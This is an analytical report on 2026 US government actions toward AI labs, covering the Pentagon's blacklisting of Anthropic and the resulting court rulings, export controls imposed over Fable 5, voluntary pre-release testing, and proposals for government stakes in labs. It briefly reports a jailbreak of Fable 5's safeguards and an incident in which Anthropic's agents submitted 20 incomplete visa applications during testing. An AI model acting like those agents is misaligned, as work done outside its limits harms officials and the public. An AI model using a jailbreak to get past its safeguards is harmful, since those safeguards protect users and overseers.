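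Anthropic's customers agree to a usage policy that restricts what they may do with Claude. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon agreed to these limits, but Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or see what the Pentagon asked the model to do.

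### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told the company to drop its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services, including those with Anthropic's rivals.

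Such a clause makes the law the only limit on what the military may do with a model, and the government's own lawyers are usually the first to interpret that law. Anthropic's policy prohibited two uses even if they were legal. The clause would therefore move the power to set permitted uses, one of the five decision rights, from the company to the state without any change in ownership.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how serious a mistake could be. That objection could disappear as models improve. Anthropic argued against surveillance because AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that Congress did not consider when it wrote the existing laws. Better models would not resolve this objection, because it is partly about what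 the law should forbid. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, had two further complaints. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him on December 4, 2025, that the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the court record contains no sign that the company tried to stop it.

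### From ultimatum to blacklisting

The break took ten days.

- On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier from their systems and contracts. Alternatively, he might use the DPA to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.
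- On February 26, Amodei publicly refused. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access it wanted.
- On February 27, at 3:47 p.m., President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
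- On March 3, Hegseth signed formal designations under two different statutes. Anthropic received the notices the next day. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".
- On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department.

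Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, because a Defense Production Act (DPA) order would have treated Claude as essential to national defense, while the designation treated Anthropic as a danger to it. It is doubtful that the DPA could also have forced Anthropic to retrain the model, and Hegseth never tested this.

Civilian agencies obeyed within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the housing finance regulator stopped using it.

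Rivals were ready to take Anthropic's place. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a memo to staff, which The Information published on March 4, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" reportedly included in that deal as "safety theater". A lab can accept the Pentagon's clause and rely on safeguards in its product to limit use, or it can insist on a written prohibition, as Anthropic did. Anthropic, however, had no way to check whether the Pentagon was complying.

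### Two statutes and two courts

The Pentagon used two laws that have similar names for the same risk. Congress enacted the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could plant malicious code in military systems. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Yale Journal on Regulation calls the act rarely used and notes that the Pentagon chose it over ordinary procurement channels.

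On March 9 Anthropic challenged the first designation in federal court in San Francisco and the second in the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban. On April 8 three appeals judges declined to suspend the second. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon later reviewed its decision and reaffirmed it on June 3, according to Foretek (2026), *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*.

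### The California ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. She read the law as covering covert acts, so it does not apply to a company that openly insists on a contract term. She wrote that under the government's reading, a vendor could become a potential adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or bargaining stubbornly.

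The government's only analysis supporting the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic's staff testified that a deployed model does not change, that the company cannot access it or shut it down, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. It argued instead that a future model might contain hidden flaws, but conceded that this was true of any developer's AI models.

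The remaining question was whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic, and here the government's own statements weakened its case. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government did not dispute the second point. As evidence of the third, Lin cited Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic's "arrogance" and a passage in the memo that listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

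The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly, and Lin found that it had not proved this. The two restrictions had been in place for about two years, during which the Pentagon cleared the company for classified work and praised its product. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the negotiations became public. The government had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of its contract. Lin reasoned that if this was the fear, signing the contract would not have protected the company.

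Lin also ruled that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and let it respond before acting. The memo's main technical claim was a mistake that the company could easily have corrected. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order barring contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin rejected one claim, that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another AI vendor by lawful means.

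### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On September 25 the appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1. Section 4713 is broader than Section 3252 in two ways. It covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, according to The National Law Review. He reasoned that "manipulate" need not imply bad intent and that the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product, not why.

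Anthropic later quoted the majority as defining the word as "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That definition has no obvious limit. It could cover every frontier lab, including those that accepted the Pentagon's clause, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. According to the National Law Review, the same reading could cover a software company that sends out updates or can cut off a customer for not paying.

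Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point. She relied on a common rule of interpretation that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the items before it. She argued that "otherwise manipulate", in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", should mean deliberately subversive or deceptive manipulation. Under a broader reading, the government could designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction officials dislike. Her reading explains why Congress used such hostile words. The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 act, although it had limited the 2010 act to adversaries.

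The training rationale also differs from the facts in the California case, where the dispute was about two sentences in a contract rather than Claude's training. Lin described those sentences as a limit that Anthropic could not enforce technologically. A lab that signed the Pentagon's clause but kept its model's refusals would still be doing what the majority called manipulation.

### Where the rulings conflict

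| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Could milder measures have worked? | The Pentagon never seriously considered any | No; the secretary could choose a "clean break" |
| Must the government hear the company first? | Yes, because nothing was urgent | No, because the Pentagon had to act quickly |
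| Why did the Pentagon act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, one judge dissenting |

Both courts can be right about the statutes, because Congress worded them differently. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but held that the statute before it did not require one.

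They disagree more directly about why the Pentagon acted. Katsas noted that the department had not retaliated against Anthropic during years of advocacy for AI safety and had kept negotiating after the company published its views. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the continued negotiations, reasoning that officials who believed a supplier might sabotage their weapons would not try to close a deal with it the day after designating it. Anthropic's earlier history does not settle the matter, because the company refused the final demand and criticized the Pentagon publicly in the same week. Lin's case also included the two social media posts, in which retaliation is easiest to see, and the ban on all business with contractors, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only a formal designation.

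Anthropic's best chance of a further hearing is the conflict over fair procedure. In August 2026, in a separate case concerning Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company, the D.C. Circuit held that the government must normally give notice and a chance to reply before applying such a label. Lin relied on that case. According to Anthropic, the September majority excused the lack of these steps because an earlier reply would not have changed Hegseth's mind.

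On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. As of November 18, the court had not announced a decision, and neither side had announced a settlement.

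In the meantime, contractors have to follow both rulings. Lin's permanent injunction removed the Section 3252 designation, but the Section 4713 designation still bars contractors from using Claude in covered work for the Pentagon, according to The National Law Review. It is unclear whether the ban covers indirect support for a defense contract, such as an accounting tool that runs on Claude. Some contractors may remove Anthropic's products altogether to be safe.

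### A vendor's veto or a buyer's choice

The Pentagon's best argument is that the president and Congress should decide how the country fights and whom it watches, because voters can remove them but cannot remove a chief executive. If a company may forbid lawful uses of a tool that the military depends on, it is in effect making policy. After the California ruling, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made a version of this argument in Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but argues that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a mission-critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander in the middle of an operation cannot stop to ask whether a strike breaches a vendor's policy. Michael's account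 of the December meeting, if accurate, is a concrete example of this problem.

The argument is stronger against Anthropic's limit on surveillance than against its limit on weapons. Engineers are well placed to judge whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets, but they have no special standing to decide how much surveillance Americans should accept. Anthropic replies that Congress has not yet considered what AI makes possible, so existing law is a poor guide to what voters want. But by that reasoning a company could override almost any law that a new technology had outgrown.

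Anthropic's best argument is that it never claimed a veto. It offered a product on stated terms, and the Pentagon could buy a different one. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The restrictions had been part of the arrangement from the start, so they were not a surprise in the middle of an operation. A supplier that refuses to sell for a certain purpose limits only what its own product does, and the government can still pursue that purpose with other tools, subject to law. Anthropic also had a practical point about the Pentagon's chosen remedy, since the department could have let the contract end if the contract was its only concern.

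The government answered that ending one contract would not remove Claude from other contractors' products. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms, and that the Pentagon had not given this reason at the time.

The strength of the democratic argument depends heavily on how many labs can supply the military. Because four labs were under contract and OpenAI was ready to sign within hours, the military lost some capability and faced a difficult transition when Anthropic refused, but it could still do everything the law allowed. If only one lab could supply a decisive model, or if all the leading labs agreed on the same limits, the military could not simply buy elsewhere. The democratic argument would then be much stronger, and the government would be more tempted to use the Defense Production Act. The opposite danger arises when the government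 is allowed to punish a refusal by other means, because a supplier that can lose unrelated private customers for refusing is not free to choose whether to sell.

### What the money shows about leverage

The Pentagon's contract gave it little leverage over Anthropic. The contract's ceiling was $200 million over two years, slightly more than two days of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026, when the company took in $16.28 billion. Hegseth's ban on business between Anthropic and defense contractors was a much larger threat because many big companies sell something to the military. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

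Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures, if they stood, would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". By October it said the blacklisting had already cost it billions in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Anthropic made the forecast while seeking an injunction and the later claim during an appeal, and neither can be checked without knowing what it would have earned otherwise. A $3 billion loss would be about 9% of a year's sales at the pace of early 2026.

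Anthropic grew despite the exclusion. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion, and by the fall its target was $1.4 trillion. Lin gave this little weight because her own injunction had blocked the broadest measures within a month. Her objection is only partly right, because the Section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout and Anthropic grew while shut out of much defense work. The episode suggests that a lab with fast-growing commercial sales can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer. It is weak evidence on whether such a lab could survive a secondary boycott, because the courts stopped the one against Anthropic early.

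The government still wanted Anthropic's newest product, Mythos. In April, while government lawyers were defending the Pentagon's designation of the company as a security risk, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on the model, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using it. Despite its efforts, the Pentagon did not get Anthropic to accept the clause.

The effect on other companies is harder to measure and may be larger. Trade associations told Lin that contractors were ending contracts and reworking their products, and feared similar treatment. An order can keep some of its force even after a court strikes it down, because the Pentagon has wide discretion over whom it hires and can quietly pass over firms that ignored the order. A smaller lab would be hurt more. If a lab earned $1 billion a year and $600 million came from the Pentagon and its contractors,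 losing 50% to 100% of that business would cost it $300 million to $600 million. Its managers might accept the clause before any official threatened them, and the public would never learn that they had wanted to refuse.

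## Government influence over model releases

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use a model it had bought. Over the same months, civilian agencies gained influence over decisions to release models through voluntary testing, a White House order and an unusual use of export controls, without the government buying shares in any lab.

### Testing agreements and the June order

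The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, tests models for dangerous capabilities before release. It cannot legally block a model and depends on developers for access. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to agree to this testing. Google and Microsoft followed in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, and xAI also joined. The Cairo Review reports that the Commerce Department published a page about the newer agreements but soon took it down. Triolo attributes the removal to disagreement inside the government about its role.

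President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order allows the government up to 30 days of early access to models and works in four steps. An earlier draft, which Trump abandoned in May, would have given the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

1. Several agencies build a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
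2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before partners receive the model, so the public release may be much later. A lab that planned a month of partner testing would have to hand over its model about two months before launch. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so it leaves out a model whose danger comes mainly from the biological information it can provide.

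The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but only for its section on model testing. Agencies keep whatever powers other laws give them, and nobody can enforce the order in court. A lab therefore could not rely on this promise when Commerce demanded a license under export law ten days later. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that the order's review periods and partner lists could become "de facto compliance expectations". The agencies finished the testing framework in August and kept it voluntary, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

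### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it.

Officials were already uneasy about who had access to Anthropic's cyber models. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports, drawing on Washington Post coverage, that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

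Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and hosts its models, then notified Anthropic that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call on another subject. They told him to contact Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every lab's frontier models. At least five other companies contacted officials too, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

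On June 12 the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Accounts differ on how much warning it gave. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. An Anthropic source said the first call came at 1 p.m., with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, the president's adviser, said Amodei refused and the government then acted reluctantly.

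Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, access to either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

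### Competing accounts of the danger

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain how they would do so.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said other public models could find the same software flaws. It argued that withdrawing models over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It later tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's report through Anthropic, agreed that the government's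 response was disproportionate.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic tested what the reported bypass had made possible, while officials worried about what users might do with a Mythos-level model if its safeguards failed more widely. An administration official told Axios that no other lab's model had reached that level. That would explain why the government restricted only Anthropic, but it does not show that this bypass exposed the dangerous capabilities. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the case for an emergency was weak.

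Officials could reply that they had to decide within a day, and that a successful cyberattack, unlike a model's withdrawal, cannot be undone. One source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness" and said a prompt fix or pause would have prevented the order. But Anthropic had tested the safeguards with the US government for weeks before the launch. A source close to the company said it had also told the government the release date several times and heard no objection.

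### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce confidentially tell a single company that it needs a license. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited two authorities. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A Commerce regulation lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

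The regulation names particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter required the same license for every foreign national in the world, including Canadians.

A second difficulty is that export law controls the "release" of technology, and a person who uses Fable 5 receives answers but never sees the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and wrote in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown cites three Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of software the same way. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access, suggesting that the department does not yet have it.

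Commerce could answer that foreign labs can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own models on the replies, a process called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this. The Harvard essay considers this argument weak because Commerce's rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The government's position is strongest when applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights.

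In early reactions, Lawfare called the legal framework "facially plausible", while Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who had assessed the Pentagon's DPA threat, said the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". On June 18 four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his evidence and for the criteria he would apply to other labs (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). They also asked whether he had followed the public notice process that the 2018 act requires. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, before any court had ruled on whether access to a model is an export, so the department can still make that argument.

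### The terms of Fable 5's return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, and on June 26 Lutnick allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). He lifted all the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks a larger number of harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, to share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, to provide staff and computing capacity for joint research, and to work toward a shared, voluntary standard for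 the industry.

Anthropic describes these promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* describes them as concessions made to get the license requirement lifted. Both can be true, since Anthropic had supported government testing for years but made the new commitments while the government was keeping the company's best products off the market.

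### OpenAI's staggered launch

On June 25, while the Fable 5 order was still in force, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American lab to limit a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and released a limited preview the next day. According to Fortune (2026), the company objected to the process becoming the "long-term default" but hoped cooperation would lead to a wider release within weeks.

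CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the administration had lifted the limits by July 8 (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The delay was shorter than Anthropic's, and OpenAI did not have to withdraw a product its customers were already using.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. It is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", which means no agency can fine a company for breaking it. Unlike the June order, it gives officials no new way to influence a particular release.

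On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to the president and his chief of staff. Hindustan Times lists three vice chairs, including Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. The force will examine risks to banks, power grids, transport and other essential services. It will also examine whether the law should require labs to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

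The task force has 120 days to report, so its deadline is February 1, 2027 if the period began on October 4. It had announced no findings by early December, but Clayton has indicated the direction it may take. On October 17 he said that people want to know that the government is "the cop on the beat", and that companies are responsible when their AI systems hack websites, according to MeriTalk (2026). He argued for mandatory reporting by citing an incident in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force has no durable strategy backed by Congress.

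### Bills in Congress

None of the leading proposals in Congress would nationalize a lab, although two texts treat nationalization as something to study. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing program. It would also require the department to prepare options for controlling superintelligence, including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 draft contains the same phrase. Congress has passed neither.

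Other lawmakers want a "kill switch". The Associated Press describes a version that would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their own systems after a breach, which would add little to state control. A law that let an official order the shutdown would give the government release authority even over models already in use. Any kill switch bill, including the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, should specify who may give the order, on what evidence, and how quickly a company can appeal.

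OpenAI's June plan would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release but would not let it block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan observes that the rule's strength depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. Anthropic's plan, published on June 10, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. Two days later the government stopped a release, and Anthropic objected that it had done so without a transparent process set out in law.

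Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Ideas under discussion include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules, some of which have Republican support. Senator Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Lawmakers still disagree about whether federal rules should replace state laws, and Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry. Overriding a veto would require a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

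A testing law would not necessarily prevent another Fable 5 order. Unless Congress also limited Commerce's export powers, officials could still use export controls to block a model they had approved under the testing law.

### How voluntary the arrangements are

The best test of whether a request is voluntary is what happens to a lab that refuses. The record of individual requests is short, and no lab is publicly known to have declined CAISI testing or the 30-day access, so nobody outside the government knows what would happen if one did.

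| Request in 2026 | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Let the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes | Anthropic refused | Government-wide ban and two supply-chain risk designations |
| Cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos | Anthropic complied, by its own side's account | No known penalty, but officials still distrusted its partner list |
| Fix or withdraw Fable 5 | Anthropic did neither by the deadline | Export controls for 18 days |
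| Limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners | OpenAI agreed but objected to a permanent system | Wider release about two weeks later |

Both refusals in the table led to penalties within a day, but both came from Anthropic, which already had bad relations with the administration. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the export controls. If that is true, the administration would probably have treated another lab the same way, but if it is false, a lab with better connections might be able to refuse without being penalized. A refusal by OpenAI or Google would help show which is true.

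OpenAI's agreement does little to show that it chose freely, because the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its models less than two weeks earlier. A person familiar with the Fable 5 order told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House" and called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". The administration official who spoke to Axios said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. That amounts to a release requirement for the most capable models, with no published standard, deadline for officials or right of appeal.

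## Public shareholdings and public-utility proposals

In June 2026, the White House restricted Anthropic and OpenAI without owning shares in either. That month, President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's Sam Altman were all discussing public ownership of AI companies. Their ideas ranged from a small gift of stock to a half stake in every large AI company. A separate idea was to regulate labs like electricity or telephone companies without changing who owns them.

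### Which powers each design moves

A passive stake gives the state only a share of the profits. The state can hold it in a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund like those Norway and Alaska built from oil revenue. A voting stake also lets the state help elect directors, who can influence what the company trains, releases and forbids.

A golden share lets its holder veto certain agreed types of decision. At an AI lab, these could include selling model weights abroad or releasing a model above some level of capability. A government holding the share could block those decisions but could not order the lab to train a particular model. The Chinese government holds golden shares in some technology companies.

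Utility regulation governs how a private company sells. Under price control, a regulator limits what the company may charge. A duty to serve requires it to supply any customer who pays the published rate. Common carriage, the traditional rule for railroads and telephone networks, requires it to carry all lawful traffic on equal terms, whatever the content.

The state could also build its own lab to compete with the private ones. This would give it full control of its own models but no new control over other developers' models.

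| Design | Hold the weights | Direct training | Approve release | Set permitted uses | Take the profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive stake | Company | Company | Company | Company | State and private owners |
| Voting stake | Company | Board, with state directors | Board, with state directors | Board, with state directors | State and private owners |
| Golden share | Company | Company | State veto, if listed | State veto, if listed | Private owners |
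| Utility regulation | Company | Company | Company, but it must then serve all customers | Law and regulator | Private owners, up to a limit |
| Public developer | State, for its own models | State, for its own models | State, for its own models | State, for its own models | State, for its own models |

### Intel and US Steel

The Trump administration has acquired stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (CBS News). The largest by value is in Intel. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later Trump announced that Tan had agreed to give the government about 10% of the company. In return, the Commerce Department was to provide up to $8.9 billion, much of it grants that Intel already expected under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law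 that subsidizes chip factories.

The Intel stake is close to the passive design. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, the government received no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Reuters columnist Mike Dolan calculated in June 2026 that Intel's value had quintupled, turning an investment of about $10 billion into one worth $50 billion. The gain does not show that public ownership helped Intel, because investors were buying AI-related shares of all kinds. Intel also received money for its stock, whereas the leading proposals would pay AI labs nothing for theirs.

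The main American example of a golden share is the government's share in US Steel. In 2025 the government demanded it as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026). The share lets the government veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or moving production abroad.

In both cases the company wanted something from the government. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* lists the DPA, the CHIPS Act and the conversion of federal loans into shares as the legal routes to other stakes. These routes are poorly suited to a lab that has no federal loans or grants and no foreign buyer. Officials could still use a contract or an export license as leverage. A lab that received a license days after donating shares would have trouble proving that it had donated them freely.

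Nvidia's case suggests that the White House can influence a company in which the government owns no shares. In November 2026, reportedly under heavy lobbying from the White House, Nvidia's board restored Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him over alleged misconduct, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. Trump said around the same time that it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake.

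### Trump's remarks and OpenAI's offer

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in an April 2026 policy document, so that people would "directly share in the upside" of AI growth. In early June the news site NOTUS reported that officials had discussed with AI companies, including OpenAI, whether they would voluntarily give up shares. Trump told reporters on June 5 that the idea "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" and that his administration would look into it. He also said that he and Sanders were not far apart on economics. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) quotes press reports that he promised on June 10 to meet 12 to 15 AI executives to discuss the idea.

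The Financial Times reported on July 2 that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of its stock. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the stake would be 1% to 5% and that the company would donate the shares at no cost to taxpayers. Altman also suggested that other leading labs contribute similar stakes. Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

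A 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. By the fall the company was seeking money at more than $1.4 trillion, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI accelerează o finanțare de 30 de miliarde de dolari*, which would value the stake at about $70 billion. A one-time payout of that amount would give each of 340 million Americans about $206. If a fund instead kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value a year, each person would get about $10 annually. The offer would therefore do little to share AI wealth unless OpenAI grows enormously or many companies join.

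Altman may have had other reasons for proposing a 5% government stake in OpenAI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises the possibility that he wants Trump's friendship or government contracts. Giving up 5% could also be a cheap way to reduce the risk of much heavier regulation.

Nobody has announced an agreement. When Time asked Trump about the US taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). In the same interview he rejected nationalizing the labs, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. He evidently doesn't regard minority stakes as nationalization, but the R Street Institute does.

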